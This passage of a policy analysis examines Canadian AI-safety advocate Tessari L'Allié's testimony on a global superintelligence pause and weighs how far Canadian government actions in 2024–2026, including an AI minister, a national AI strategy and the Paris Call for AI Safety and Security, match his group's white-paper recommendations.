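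In the second hour, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, gave the committee some precedents. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian industrialist, paid for the first Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, held in Nova Scotia in 1957, and Miotti credited the conferences with shaping Mikhail Gorbachev's views. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, Britain and Japan banned human reproductive cloning, and scores of countries followed. These examples support Tessari L'Allié's view that a country like Canada can prepare the ground, but they are weaker evidence that rivals will give up something they badly want. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons only after both had built them, and cloning people offered no military advantage.

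Karadeglija (2026) reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* that in September 2026 the heads of some of the biggest AI companies were calling for action on the risks, and Trump vehemently opposed it. Tessari L'Allié had told the committee that the Trump administration was unlikely to lead talks, and he expects minds to change only in a crisis. The reported events are consistent with his views, but they leave his prediction with little support so far. It is also hard to test, because he didn't say how bad the crisis would have to be.

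Others in Ottawa were considering smaller alliances. At a June meeting there, one policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that Canada first needed a coalition of middle powers (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, 2026). In March, Yoshua Bengio had told a Senate committee that international coordination was the only stable long-term option. He admitted this sounded idealistic and suggested starting with countries that already agreed (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). Such a coalition could work on the treaty text that Tessari L'Allié wants and wouldn't have to wait for Trump or Xi.

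### A global pause but few new laws

Saini also asked whether regulation helps or hinders innovation. Tessari L'Allié called it a tough question and mostly talked about whether laws can keep up with AI. He said a good rule for today's AI may be out of date next month. He compared current AI to a bear cub. Parliament could write a law against scratches and bites, but if the law took five years, it would have to deal with a full-grown grizzly. He said the white paper didn't call for much new regulation. He preferred simple measures, such as labelling and a deepfake ban, and more money and power for existing regulators like the Privacy Commissioner.

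He wants a worldwide halt to the most powerful AI but few new laws at home, because companies elsewhere are building the systems he fears most. AIGS Canada argued in both of its earlier white papers that without global coordination, domestic rules would simply push AI development to other countries, and in 2025 he wrote that countries which paused alone would be at the mercy of those which didn't. He therefore wants a treaty to deal with superintelligence, and Canadian law to deal with scams, deepfakes and other harms that a single country can reduce.

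Miotti drew a different conclusion and asked Canada to ban superintelligence on its own soil as an example to other countries. Tessari L'Allié says Canada is unlikely to build it first, so the country would give up little by banning it, and its diplomats could cite the ban abroad.

He also wants more regulation than he described to Saini. The white paper includes a ban on unacceptable capabilities, which would need a new law and someone to test for them. Later in the hearing he described a regulator that could change its rules weekly or even daily, under close independent oversight, and told Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, that he couldn't say in advance whether it would work. This is close to what he had wanted from the AI and Data Act. The bill's failure seems to have changed what he asks for first more than what he thinks a good law would contain.

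### What the government did

AIGS Canada says that the government adopted the top recommendation of both its 2023 and 2024 white papers. The claim about the 2023 paper is well supported. The group had asked for an expert AI team in the Privy Council Office by mid-2024. In July 2024 the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) appointed Mark Schaan, an ISED official, as deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI in that office. Schaan told the Global Government Forum that his secretariat began at the end of that month (*Boosting productivity with AI*, 2025).

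The second claim is half right. The group had asked for a Ministry of AI, and in May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon the country's first minister of AI and digital innovation, so AI was represented in cabinet as the group wanted. But the group also wanted the ministry kept separate from ISED, the department that promotes the AI industry, and ISED still supports the minister who would regulate that industry. ISED's *Mark Schaan* shows that Schaan was the minister's most senior official from July 2025 and is now an associate deputy minister at ISED.

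Neither match proves that AIGS Canada caused the decision. Tessari L'Allié argues that the group had influence because few other organizations were asking for these things. But Tech Policy Press' *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* also urged the government to pair its new safety institute with a central body that could turn research into policy. The government had its own reasons to act, too. It had put $2.4 billion into AI in its 2024 budget and needed someone to coordinate the spending. AIGS Canada may have helped, but showing that would take an official's testimony or an internal document. The two recommendations were also among the cheapest on the lists. The bill died, and the safety institute, which opened in November 2024, got far less money than the group had sought for research.

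The 2025 white paper set a deadline of September 2026. Carney's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, came out on June 4, 2026. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes a plan to protect Canadians, build skills, spread the use of AI and support Canadian companies and infrastructure. The plan overlaps most with his request for resilience, especially on computing power under Canadian control. He had told the ethics committee that this was important in case the United States cut off access. But he had noted in the white paper that the minister was already working on some of these measures, so the overlap is weak evidence of his influence.

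The strategy is cautious about legislation. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, reported that it repeated earlier promises of privacy and online safety laws, including tools against deepfakes, but proposed no new rules for how companies and individuals should use AI. This is close to what Tessari L'Allié told Saini he wanted. He and the government differ more on what to prepare for. He had asked for a task force on artificial general intelligence under the prime minister and a global summit by early 2026. When Carney launched the strategy, he announced child safety standards as the priority for that month's G7 summit.

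By September, Solomon was saying that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). On November 9 the government announced it had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong.

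This declaration is the closest Ottawa has come to his second recommendation, though Scott connected it to calls from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian AI pioneer. It doesn't pause anything, and Canada joined as one of six governments, while Tessari L'Allié had wanted it to lead. In his 2024 brief, he called it essential that a regulator have the power to order a company to cease operations. The Paris Call includes a promise to shut down dangerous systems, but it is unclear who would enforce it, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.
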